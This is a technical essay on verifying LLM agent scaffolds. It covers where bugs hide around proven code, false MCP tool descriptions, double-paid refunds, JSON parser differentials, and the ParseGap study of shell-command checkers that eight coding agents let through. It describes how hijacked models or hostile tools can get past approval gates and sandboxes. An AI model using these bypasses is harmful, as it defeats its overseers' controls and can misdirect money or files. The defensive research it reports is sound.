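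The Csmith result is good evidence for this because the same tool tested verified and unverified compilers. The evidence from distributed systems is weaker. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs, or about 2%. At that rate, a sample of 16 bugs would probably include no protocol bugs even without verification.

A fairer comparison excludes management tools, storage engines and other features that the prototypes mostly lacked. That leaves 58 reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols, including the 12 protocol bugs. At that ratio, the researchers would have found about three protocol bugs alongside the 11 interface bugs, but they found none. This is only suggestive, because they gathered the two sets in different ways and warn against comparing the counts directly.

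In a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. None of these studies makes that comparison, so they support the claim that proofs remove bugs, but not that a proof is the best use of a given budget.

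The word "verified" may draw testing away from the places where bugs remain. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why its proofs do not guarantee this. Within a month after the limits of seL4's theorem on information leaks were written down, Anna Lyons discovered that two programs the kernel was meant to keep apart could signal to each other through a piece of processor state. The kernel never used that state, so the hardware model behind the proofs had left it out.

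In a Hacker News thread that bumbledraven (2026) started, a reader objected that the lean-zip post's title implied a flaw in the proof when the proved code had no bugs. The reader is right about the proof. But someone who installs the library also gets the runtime, and Lean's slides describe the project simply as having "proved the code correct".

None of this measures whether people test less after a proof. CompCert's printers lacked unit tests, but so do many programs that nobody has verified. The second reading is therefore plausible but unproven, while data support the first, at least for compilers. Either reading is a reason to move testing effort from the proved core to the unproved parts around it.

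### What carries over to agent scaffolds

Agent scaffolds will probably have bugs in the same places as these earlier systems. A scaffold also has a small layer of code that turns an approved decision into an action. This code parses the model's request, writes out the call for the payment service, retries after a timeout and reloads the order record after a restart. Writing out the call is much the same job as CompCert's printer did, and reloading the record is much the same job as Verdi's recovery code did.

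The test methods also apply to the shop. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that links small test programs directly to the interface code, without the verified part, and injects faults. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. The shop could likewise replace the model with a script that proposes chosen refunds, then duplicate messages and make lookups fail. They also tested the verifier by giving it programs that should fail, and tested the specification by deleting code to see whether the proof still passed. If the proof still passes after the shop deletes the check that s + g ≤ 500, it does not depend on that check.

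These proportions do not carry over to scaffolds, so "11 of 16" is not a sound estimate of where a scaffold's risk lies. A compiler's surroundings change slowly. Processor designers publish manuals and keep old instructions working, so a corrected printer tends to stay correct. A payment provider's service may change within a week, so tests of it go out of date. The shop also has to keep its specification consistent with code that another company owns and may not let it see, whereas CompCert's developers had trouble keeping even two of their own files consistent.

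Rare bugs are also a greater risk in a scaffold than in a compiler. CompCert's remaining bugs did little harm partly because hardly any program triggered them, but a hijacked model can keep proposing unusual inputs until one causes a failure. The attacks on Sancus_V and VRASED are therefore a closer precedent than the compiler bugs.

None of these systems requested human approval while running, so twenty years of verified software provide no evidence about A4, the assumption that someone read the request.

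## Testing whether tools do what their descriptions say

The largest unproved part of the refund agent is usually the payment tool. Another company may have written it, and it moves money, which is what the shop cares about most. A proof cannot contain the tool itself, so it uses a tool specification, which states the tool's results and side effects.

Suppose a call x runs while the world is in state w. Let Spec(x, w) be the set of outcomes that the specification allows, where an outcome (r, e) is a reply r together with effects e. The assumption is that

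> for every call x that runs, the real outcome (r, e) is in Spec(x, w).

An engineer who specifies a $400 refund will probably allow two outcomes: the tool returns "refunded" and pays $400 once, or it returns "failed" and pays nothing. If the tool returns "failed" after paying, the customer has $400 but the order record shows no refund, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The model reads the tool's description, a few plain-language sentences separate from the specification. A misleading description can undermine the guarantee if an engineer copies it into the specification, which is tempting when the code is long or belongs to someone else. Misleading the model alone doesn't undermine it, because the proof already allows the model to output anything.

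### Deriving a specification from possible losses

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. An engineer lists the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then defines a possible loss for each value. The engineer then looks for behaviour of the whole system that could cause each loss, and writes requirements to prevent that behaviour.

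Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The leak involves no attacker and no faulty tool. Their analysis produces two requirements, one to keep private details out of emails and one to notify everyone promptly. They then restate both as rules about tool calls that software can check, for example that one email call to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

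The refund agent's shop wants to pay each refund only once, so the loss is paying it twice. A tool could cause that loss by paying and then reporting a failure, or by retrying on its own. Each approved refund must therefore lead to at most one payment. An engineer who started from the description "refunds an order" could easily have missed this requirement.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a program that searches every run of a model up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. However, the tools in that model behave as specified. The notification rule counts calls to the email tool, so it would be satisfied even if the mail server silently dropped every message.

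The rules also need labels on data and tools, such as "private" or "can write to the outside". Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool server to supply them. They write that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that tools from an open market would need trusted vendors or certification. They hope that software will eventually verify some labels against the tools' code.

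### Comparing descriptions with code

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which tool servers describe and offer tools. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared such descriptions with the code behind them. For a tool T, they define

> DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ_claim is the functionality claimed in the description, and Φ_act is the functionality the code provides. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the claimed and actual effects on the environment. The description includes the tool's name and its input schema, which lists the arguments and their types.

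The formula requires functionality to match exactly, but a description may list effects that never happen, just as Metere's manifests may declare capabilities that a skill never uses. A proof about side effects mainly needs the condition on effects.

Shi and colleagues divide the inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool for finding files. They tested their checker on 280 faulty pairs of description and code, 40 for each subtype. A language model drafted the pairs, and a person selected them.

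| Subtype | Example | Faults caught, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" also searches cloud storage | 38 |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" searches only local files | 40 |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" deletes the file | 40 |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" could mean almost anything | 26 |
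| Resource overconsumption | The search first builds an index of the whole disk | 40 |
| State mutation | The search opens the folder's permissions to every user | 39 |
| Data leakage | The search uploads the query to another server | 40 |

The checker, DCIChecker, works in six steps:

1. Find the places where the code registers tools, and copy out each tool's name, arguments and description.
2. Start from the tool's main function and follow its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels down, leaving out routine libraries.
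3. List the calls that could affect the outside world, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where these are known.
4. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and which subtype applies if they are not.
5. Ask the same model, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent.
6. If the two answers differ, show the model both sets of reasons and ask for a final decision.

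The procedure uses two opposite questions because a language model tends to give the answer that a question suggests. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, the first question alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The second found all of them, but about one in five of its alarms was false. The full procedure found 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

DCIChecker never runs the tool and follows calls only within the project, which seriously limits what it can check about payments. A payment tool is often a thin layer of code that forwards the request to the provider's server. Reading this code can confirm that it forwards the right amount, but not that the provider then pays it, so A1 (the tool pays the stated amount) would remain untested.

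### How many tools have a false description

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure is 9.93% because it divides by all 19,200 tools, including those without descriptions. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8%, about 470 tools or 2.8% of those with a description. The number of tools with undeclared side effects could be higher, because each tool was counted only under its main fault.

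One flagged tool submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, a person must approve each order first, but the code submits the order directly. If a shop relied on such a description and had no approval step of its own, no one would approve its orders. Another tool, described as converting PDF files locally, uploads them to an external service.

Servers with three or more flagged tools make up 8.27% of all servers but contain 60.3% of the cases. This partly reflects server size, since servers with more tools would tend to have more flagged tools even if faults were spread at random. Still, finding one false description is a good reason to check the other tools on that server. It also makes sense to look for the same kind of fault first, because among servers with several flagged tools, 66% of the cases belonged to their server's most common subtype.

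#### Correcting the estimate

To measure errors, the researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 cleared tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools were in fact consistent, and five of the cleared ones were inconsistent. These error rates can be applied to all 17,030 tools:

> flagged and inconsistent: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
>
> cleared but inconsistent: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
>
> share inconsistent: (1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13.0%

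The true share is therefore probably a little higher than 11.2%, but five missed cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval for the share of cleared tools that are inconsistent is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts the overall share between about 11.5% and 16%.

The same arithmetic lowers the checker's recall, the share of inconsistent tools that it finds. In the hand-checked sample it found 192 of 197, or 97%. But half the tools in that sample were flagged, compared with only about one in nine in the full collection. Each flagged tool in the sample therefore represents fewer than 10 tools, while each cleared one represents about 76, so the five misses represent about 378 tools. Across all the tools, recall is about 1,831 / 2,209, or 83%, and could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The 96% accuracy of the checker's alarms still applies to the full collection because it depends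 only on flagged tools.

The most useful figure for an organization deciding whether to install a tool is the share of cleared tools that still don't match their descriptions, which is 2.5%. If an agent used ten cleared tools and their faults were independent, the chance that at least one didn't match its description would be 22%.

#### Other counts

Ordinary software may be no better. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) examined 1,991 documented functions from 20 open-source projects in four programming languages. They confirmed errors in 11%, which they call a conservative lower bound. Their definition is also narrower, because it covers only documentation that contradicts the code or promises something missing from it, and deliberately excludes undocumented behaviour. When they simply asked language models to find inconsistencies, the models flagged 82% to 97% of functions,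 largely because documentation is always less detailed than code.

Any such percentage therefore depends heavily on which omissions count as faults. Someone checking a proof about side effects can't ignore omissions, because an undocumented payment matters more to that proof than a promised feature that is missing.

A larger survey covers more programming languages but is less precise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied 10,831 MCP servers and sorted description faults into 18 types. They counted 3,449 cases where the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 where it didn't describe the return value, and 773 where it omitted side effects. A small and now dated model, gpt-4o-mini, identified the faults, and the paper variously calls what it counted cases, tools and servers, so the counts are better evidence of which faults are common than of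 how common they are.

The most common fault was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. This is a problem when a gate's rule identifies a tool only by name. If two servers offer a tool called "refund", the specification may describe one while the call goes to the other.

### What MCP says about trust

MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, there are four yes-or-no hints, and the default for each is the cautious answer:

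- readOnlyHint: the tool changes nothing (default: no).
- destructiveHint: its changes may destroy something (default: yes).
- idempotentHint: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe (default: no).
- openWorldHint: it deals with outside parties (default: yes).

The Model Context Protocol's specification for tools, *Tools* (2026), does not ask anyone to verify tool annotations. It requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because, as the blog post explains, whoever writes a hostile server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The post recommends using annotations for things like confirmation prompts, and relying on network controls or sandboxing wherever safety depends on how a tool behaves.

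According to the post, many servers supply no annotations, clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. Trusting a server's author also does not rule out many of the faults above, since even an honest payment provider can publish a false description by mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that descriptions often become false by accident, when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the text.

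### What an accurate description can leave out

A tool's description can be accurate and still omit something the proof needs, such as units. The MCP specification contains two sample weather tools, one that reports New York's temperature as 72°F and another that reports 22.5 in Celsius. The second has an output schema, which formally defines the format of its results. The schema requires the temperature to be a number but gives the unit only in a comment, so software that validates results against it would accept 72 as a temperature in Celsius.

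Suppose the refund agent's gate takes amounts in cents and its tool takes them in dollars. If the model proposes a refund of 45,000, the gate treats it as $450 and allows it, but the tool pays $45,000.

Defaults can cause errors when the tool and the gate handle a missing argument differently. Suppose the amount is optional, and the tool refunds the whole order when no amount is given. If the gate treats a missing amount as zero, then s + g is no larger than before, and the gate allows a full refund of a $900 order. The description "refunds an order, in full or in part" would still be accurate, but it doesn't mention the default.

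A refund can also partly succeed. A customer who paid with both a gift card and a credit card may get the gift card money back while the credit card refund fails. MCP marks a failed call with a single flag, isError, whether the arguments were wrong or the service behind the tool failed. A tool that rejects a badly formatted date has normally changed nothing, but a payment service that fails halfway may already have paid out some of the money. The specification recommends passing both kinds of error to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

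Tools can also change after they are tested. An MCP server may change its list of tools at any time. It should notify clients, but only if it has declared that it sends such notices and the client has subscribed to them. The notices cover changes to the list, so this rule doesn't require notice when a provider changes a tool's code but leaves its description the same.

### A refund that pays twice

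Time-outs deserve a closer look, because they can defeat a tool that does exactly what its description promises. Suppose a customer is owed $400:

1. The order record shows s = 0. The model proposes g = 400, and the gate allows it because 0 + 400 ≤ 500.
2. The provider pays $400 within two seconds, but the network delays its reply.
3. After 30 seconds the scaffold gives up. It has no confirmation, so it leaves the record at s = 0.
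4. The scaffold retries the call. If the retry passes through the gate, the gate finds s = 0 again and allows it.
5. The provider pays another $400 and confirms. The record now shows s = 400, but the customer has S = 800.

The tool paid the stated amount each time it received a call, but its specification omitted a third outcome, in which the tool pays the $400 and the scaffold receives no reply. The scaffold can't distinguish this from a call that gets no reply and pays nothing, so retrying could pay the $400 twice and giving up could leave it unpaid.

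The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves this problem unsolved. When a client closes the connection on which it is waiting for a reply, MCP's draft rules for HTTP require the server to treat this as a cancellation. The server should stop work "as soon as practical" and must not send any more messages about the request. A server that has already paid therefore cannot report the payment on that connection. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision also removed sessions, so a server cannot use a protocol-level session to recognise a repeated call.

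One partial remedy is to add up requested refunds, as in AWS's example of the three transfers, and subtract a refund only after confirming that it wasn't paid. Retrying the $400 refund then brings the total to $800, so the gate sends the retry to a person. This fails if the retry code sits between the gate and the tool, because the second call doesn't pass through the gate. It also doesn't prevent smaller duplicate payments. If a $200 refund is paid twice, the $400 total satisfies the $500 rule, but the shop has lost $200.

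### Contract tests

Finding these problems costs least in a test account, before the agent handles real money. A contract test runs the tool on chosen calls and compares the outcome with the specification. For the refund tool, the shop should try small and large amounts, leave out each optional argument, send the same call twice, and refund an order with two payment methods. To test a time-out, it can put a small program between the scaffold and the tool to forward the request and discard the reply. In every case, the shop should check the money in the provider's account records, since the tool's own reply is also under test.

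Doshi and colleagues' analysis helps in choosing which calls to test, because each loss it identifies suggests a run that might cause it. MCP's output schemas help less. A server must return results that fit its schema, and clients should check that they do, but a result can fit the schema and still be false.

Contract tests miss faults that appear only with untried inputs. A tool that only reads files in every test may write one when it receives an unusual argument, as some command-line utilities do. Test accounts can also behave differently from live ones, and a hostile author can write a tool that runs harmful code only outside tests. Tests can easily overlook undeclared effects too. A test that checks only the refund would pass a tool that also uploads the customer's message, so the shop should record the tool's network traffic during tests.

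### Pinned versions

A passed test is evidence about the version the shop tested. Pinning means the scaffold runs only that version, which it identifies by a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. For an MCP tool, the scaffold can also store a hash of the name, description and schema, and block calls to the tool if any of them changes. The shop repeats the contract tests before switching to a new version.

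Pinning works well for code that runs on the shop's own computers but poorly for a remote service, because the shop can pin the service's description but not the program behind it. The shop should therefore repeat the contract tests for a payment provider on a schedule, perhaps daily, though the provider may still change something an hour after they pass. Pinning also delays security fixes, so a shop that never reviews new versions will end up running an old, vulnerable one.

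### Idempotency keys

Tests and pinning will not prevent the double refund, because it can happen even when the tool works correctly and its version has not changed. The scaffold can prevent it by sending the same idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended refund, with every attempt. The provider stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. In the example, the second call would return "refunded $400" and the customer would receive $400 in total.

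The scaffold has to create the key before the first attempt and save it where a restart can't erase it. It should not leave this to the model, which might generate a new key for each attempt. MCP's own request number can't serve as the key, at least when a tool pauses a call to ask for more information, because the specification requires a different number when the client sends the call again. CometAPI's guide to the July 2026 revision warns developers not to complete a purchase before such a pause, and recommends using an idempotency key or splitting the operation into stages.

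The provider must support idempotency keys, but MCP does not force it to. TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The idempotentHint annotation cannot replace keys, because it marks a tool as safe to call again with the same arguments, and two legitimate refunds can have the same arguments. If a customer receives two broken cups and the shop refunds $20 for each, a tool that ignored repeated arguments would pay only once. Giving each refund its own key lets the tool distinguish the second refund from a retry of the first.

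Keys don't prevent a duplicate refund if the two attempts carry different keys. This can happen if the scaffold reports the time-out to the model and the model proposes the refund again, perhaps with a slightly different reason. The scaffold then treats it as a new refund and creates a new key. It is safer to block further refunds on an order until the scaffold has confirmed whether the last one went through. Keys prevent only repeat payments, so they would not stop the tool from paying $45,000 where the gate read $450.

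### Reading the state back

The last check is to ask the provider, after each action, how much it has now paid on the order, and to compare the answer with the expected total. This would catch a wrong unit, an unexpected default, a partial refund or a change in the provider's software, because it compares S with s directly and does not depend on the cause. It also gives the scaffold a way to handle silence:

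1. Mark the refund as "unknown" and allow no other refund on that order.
2. Look up the payment by its key.
3. If the provider has paid, record the payment and finish.
4. If the provider shows that the payment failed, retry with the same key.
5. If the answer is still unclear after a set time, send the case to a person.

Reading back comes too late to prevent the first bad payment, though it can prevent later ones. A lookup straight after a time-out may also miss a payment that is on its way, because many services take a moment to update their records. Step 4 therefore requires a definite failure, and the retry keeps its old key even then.

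The lookup should preferably use a different route from the tool, such as the provider's daily statement or a separate account interface. If the same faulty or hostile server handles both the payment and the lookup, the two results may agree and both be wrong. The shop also finds only the problems that show up in the records it checks. If a refund tool quietly uploaded customers' messages, as the PDF converter uploaded its files, the order records would still match exactly.

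## Checking that the approved call is the call that runs

If the account records show that a customer received $5,000 when the gate had allowed $50, the shop still has to find out why. The payment tool may have malfunctioned, or it may have paid the amount it read in the call while the gate read a different one. In the second case, the assumption that the gate and the tool read the same amount in the same call (A2) is false. Testing the tool alone can't establish A2, because A2 also depends on the gate and on everything that handles the call between the two programs.

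### From the model's text to the payment

A refund typically goes through five stages:

1. The model writes text that contains the tool's name and the arguments.
2. A parser turns the text into a data structure, with fields such as an order number and an amount.
3. The gate tests its rule on those fields.
4. A serialiser writes the call out as text again, so that it can travel to the tool.
5. The executor, here the payment tool, parses that text with its own parser and pays.

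The guarantee holds only if the executor and the gate interpret every allowed call the same way. Refused calls don't matter because they are never executed. For the $500 rule, agreement on the order number and the amount would be enough, but requiring agreement on the whole call is safer because a later rule may depend on another field.

How hard this is to achieve depends on what the scaffold sends on. Some gates inspect a copy of the model's text and then forward the original. They need

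> read_tool(text) = read_gate(text) for every text the model could write and the gate would allow.

Other gates throw the text away and forward only the call x that they parsed. They need

> read_tool(write(x)) = x for every call x that the gate allows.

The second condition is much easier to meet because the shop controls how its serialiser writes. In the first condition, a hijacked model controls the text and can search for a string that the two parsers read differently.

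A verified gate doesn't guarantee that either condition holds. For example, Shivakumar and colleagues' Lean proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies, the transport of calls as JSON or the dispatch to tools, all of which the paper lists as trusted.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

Agents usually send tool calls as JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. A parser differential occurs when two components interpret the same input differently. JSON allows several of these, even between parsers that both follow the standard.

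*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) says that field names within an object "should" be unique, but does not require it. It calls the behaviour of software that receives an object with repeated names "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last value, others report an error, and some return every value. So in the earlier example of the repeated amount field, the gate that checks 50 and the tool that pays 5,000 can both conform to the standard.

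The standard also lets each parser limit the range and precision of numbers. Many parsers store every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which has 53 bits of precision. Bray therefore promises exact agreement among parsers only for integers between −(2^53 − 1) and 2^53 − 1.

Suppose the shop has to pay a refund into account 9007199254740993, which is 2^53 + 1. TechEmpower explains that this is the first whole number the 64-bit format cannot hold. The format can hold 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 but nothing in between, so under the usual rounding rule the parser rounds the account number to 9007199254740992. According to Chainlink's developer note *JSON Integer Precision*, Python reads such numbers in full, whereas JavaScript's standard parser rounds them without raising an error.

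If the gate is written in Python and the tool in JavaScript, the gate confirms that account 9007199254740993 belongs to the customer, but the tool pays account 9007199254740992, which may belong to someone else. The amount is correct, both parsers conform to the standard, and the logs show no error. If the gate is in JavaScript and the tool in Python, the gate reads both account numbers as the same number, so permission to pay one account also allows payment to the other.

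The rounding can also happen before the gate's check. If the gate rounds the number and forwards only its own version, the gate and the tool read the same number and A2 is true, but the refund still goes to the wrong account. A test should therefore compare the tool's reading with the model's original text as well as with the gate's reading.

Something similar happens in ordinary use. The forum post *Issue with large integer values being rounded in HTTP Request node responses* reports that in n8n, an automation product, the identifier 918376628608843776 became 918376628608843800 without an error message. The parser probably didn't change the number, because the original is a multiple of 128 and the 64-bit format can hold it exactly. JavaScript writes out only as many digits as it needs to identify the stored value and fills the remaining places with zeros, which would explain the new ending.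 A program that reads every digit of the new number would then look up a different record.

Other mismatches are merely annoying because a strict parser rejects the call before it can cost anyone money. *Why integer tool input is converted into float internally by Crew ai* describes how the agent framework CrewAI changed the argument 60000 to 60000.0, and an MCP server that expected a whole number rejected the call.

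The shop can avoid most of these problems by using only part of JSON. It can write account numbers as text in quotation marks and amounts as whole cents, and reject any call with a repeated field name, an unknown field or a number outside the safe range. Under I-JSON, a stricter profile of JSON reproduced by The RFC Archive, senders should not include numbers that need more than 64-bit precision. But the sender here is a model that may output anything, so the gate has to enforce such limits itself.

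### ParseGap

The problem is harder for coding agents because they act mostly by writing commands for a shell, the program that interprets and runs them. A shell command can contain variables, nested commands, and patterns that stand for file names, so a gate has to reproduce much of the shell's own behaviour to judge the command correctly.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a November preprint, tested eight coding agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In all eight, a checker parses the command and reaches a decision, and the agent then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again.

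Li gives each command to the product's unmodified checker and records the decision. Separately, the test system runs the command in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container with no network connection, and records which programs start and which files change. A command counts as active if it has at least one effect that the test policy forbids. If the checker allows an active command, that is a violation. Running the command in Bash shows what it does, so the test doesn't need a third parser to interpret it.

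The main policy permits a short list of programs for inspecting files and forbids lasting changes. Li assembled 4,174 active cases in six sets. The table gives the lowest, highest and median share of cases that the eight checkers allowed under this policy.

| Test set | Active cases | Lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses from public advisories | 33 | 6% to 64% | 30% |
| Combinations of shell grammar | 405 | 1.5% to 56% | 4% |
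| Attack templates | 968 | 1% to 46% | 7% |
| Mutated commands | 2,685 | 4% to 49% | 9% |
| Arguments of permitted programs | 55 | 16% to 85% | 75% |
| Changes to project files | 28 | 14% to 96% | 54% |

The test commands were chosen to cause trouble, so these rates show where the checkers are weak, not how often an agent goes wrong in daily use. Five of the eight checkers allowed at most 4% of the grammar cases, which suggests their parsers are fairly good. But three of those five allowed more than 70% of the argument cases.

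Li traces the violations to 17 distinct root causes. Seven are parser differentials, five concern arguments, environment settings or output files, two concern confinement or the classification of dangerous commands, and one is a rule that wrongly overrides another. The remaining two are permissive defaults that the products' makers chose deliberately. Li also sorts the main failures by the boundary at which execution diverges from what was authorised.

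Parsing mismatches occur when the checker and the shell split the input into commands differently, or read different words in the same command. In one case, a fault in a shared parsing library hid a second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Running two products to cross-check each other therefore adds little protection if both use the same parser.

At the boundary of utility arguments, the checker and the shell parse every word the same way, but certain arguments can make a program that normally only reads files write a file or start another program. The eight checkers each allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 cases of this kind. A perfect shell parser would not have caught them, because the program that receives these arguments, not the shell, interprets them with its own parser.

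The confinement boundary concerns the sandbox, the restrictions that the operating system places on a running program. With Codex CLI's read-only sandbox on, none of the 55 argument cases changed a file. But when a command matched one of the user's "allow" rules, Codex CLI also turned the sandbox off, and 39 of the 55 cases matched. A user who added rules for apparently harmless commands therefore lost the sandbox's protection against mistakes in those rules.

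Li then ran the complete products with two current models. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model, 14 of which had restriction rules in place. They occurred in 56 of the 66 trials with such rules. The prompts asked directly for the test commands, so the trials show that the gates can be bypassed, but not how often an attacker would find a way to do it.

Li counted 171 public security advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 are spread across ten mainstream products. An advisory records that someone found a flaw, not that it caused an accident, and products that attract more scrutiny will have more advisories.

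### ShellPlan

One response is to improve how the checker interprets commands. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert each command into a simplified standard form and judge that form, while the shell runs the original. Their system is fast and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of harmless commands in the main test. But the checker and the shell still interpret the command separately, so their interpretations could differ. Liu and colleagues say the system does not replace sandboxing or protection against changes between the check and the execution.

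Li's repair, ShellPlan, removes the shell's reading altogether:

1. It translates the command once into a plan, a tree in which each node names a program, its arguments and any files for input or output. It escalates to a person anything outside a strict subset of the shell language.
2. It checks each node against the policy. For 20 core utilities and a few version-control commands, it also checks the arguments against a list of permitted forms.
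3. It fills in whatever becomes known only at run time, such as the file names that match a pattern, and checks the arguments again.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program directly, with the arguments in the plan.

This is the rule of single interpretation, under which a system parses the model's output once, checks the result, and executes that same result. A parser bug can still make ShellPlan misparse what the model wrote, and ShellPlan would then check and run the same incorrect parse. The command might do the wrong thing, but it would still have been checked against the policy.

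Li proves two theorems about this design. Theorem 6.1 guarantees that if ShellPlan can't translate a command or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. It also guarantees that if the policy accepts the plan, every program ShellPlan itself starts is either a node of the plan that has passed the run-time checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes used for checking. In both cases, no part of the command's text reaches a shell.

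Theorem 6.1 limits what ShellPlan starts, but a program that it starts could launch others or write files. Theorem 6.2 limits those effects if ShellPlan knows the permitted arguments of every program in the plan. In that case, the only programs that run are those in the plan, the probes, and helpers that trusted settings call for. The only files that change are the approved output files, two kinds of routine housekeeping file, and any files those helpers write.

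This second theorem rests on two assumptions, which Li happens to label A1 and A2. They are not the refund agent's:

- Li's A1: the computer's settings and installed programs outside the project folder are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files inside the project.
- Li's A2: the specified programs behave as ShellPlan's lists say. Given permitted arguments, they interpret their options as expected, write no files beyond the stated exceptions, and start other programs only where trusted settings call for it.

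Li's A2 amounts to a set of tool specifications, the kind of assumption that contract tests address. Removing the shell's parser still leaves each program's own parser, and the proof depends on an assumption about that parser.

Li's theorems do not cover confidentiality, so an admitted plan may read private files outside the project. Theorem 6.2 also excludes programs without a list of permitted arguments and anything that runs the project's own code, such as a test suite. In one experiment where Li's policy also permitted a test runner, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that the reference policy forbids, and the test runner caused all 44.

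### The audit of Li's A2

In programs such as these, some options take the next word as their value. If ShellPlan treats an option as taking a value and the program does not, ShellPlan reads the next word as a setting, while the program may read it as a file name. Li tested 1,213 options of the 20 specified utilities against the installed programs and found no mismatch over whether an option takes a value. The first round of testing had found nine such mismatches, which are parser differentials of the kind ShellPlan was built to eliminate.

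Li also ran nine commands under each of 85 permitted version-control settings, and no unexpected program started in any of the 765 runs. In terms of the five steps, this moves Li's A2 from "assumed" to "tested", but only in part. The scan of options covered how particular versions of the programs read their arguments, but not every file they might write.

ShellPlan's own code went through three rounds of review, by hand and with automated tests. The first found 15 root causes of errors, eight of them security flaws. The second found 18, including six security flaws. In the third, Li froze the code and tried 43 new security probes. None of the 21 active probes got past the read-only policies, but in one case a policy that permits writing failed to protect some version-control files.

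Fourteen security flaws in two rounds is a lot for a program with a containment theorem, but it is roughly what the record of CompCert and IronFleet would suggest. The theorems are about a formal model of ShellPlan, and the flaws were in ShellPlan's code or in the model's assumptions. A clean result on 21 probes is encouraging, but a fourth reviewer with fresh ideas could easily find another flaw.

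The best evidence comes from a test in which Li replayed 60 recorded runs of other people's coding agents, following a plan fixed in advance. ShellPlan admitted 348 commands under the read-only policy, and none had a forbidden effect beyond the exceptions in Li's A2. Li calculates that the true rate of such effects on commands like these is probably below about 1.1%. ShellPlan's output also matched Bash's exactly in 343 comparisons.

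In a separate collection of 1,523 commands, one did produce different output. ShellPlan printed an empty value where Bash printed text. The command was harmless, but an agent that acts on the empty value could still make a mistake. Anyone who replaces an executor therefore has to show both that the new one does nothing forbidden and that it runs permitted commands correctly.

### What ShellPlan costs

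In a benchmark with ten models, agents under ShellPlan completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without a gate. None of 90 attack runs succeeded under ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a gate. With a gate that used a language model as judge, agents completed 87 of the harmless tasks, but the gate let six attacks through. It also took about six seconds per task, compared with about a thousandth of a second for ShellPlan.

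Fifteen of the 19 lost tasks came from the 40 runs that deliberately included requests for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support, where completion fell from 40 to 25. On the other 60 runs, which were ordinary development tasks, it fell from 53 to 49. The loss also depended heavily on the model. The six strongest models completed 56 of 60 tasks under ShellPlan, while the four smaller ones dropped from 33 of 40 to 18.

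Coverage looks worse on recorded agent runs. ShellPlan admitted 75% of the read-only steps in one collection but none of the 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing the working folder, which ShellPlan can't yet handle. That looks fixable, but until it's fixed, the gate would be useless to a team whose agent writes commands this way.

The benchmark had no human approver, so an escalated command failed, whereas in practice it would go to a person. ShellPlan escalated at least one command in 54 of the 100 harmless runs, so a team that adopted it would send its reviewers many requests, nearly all about safe commands. The gate would strengthen the assumption about readings but weaken the assumption that people read what they approve.

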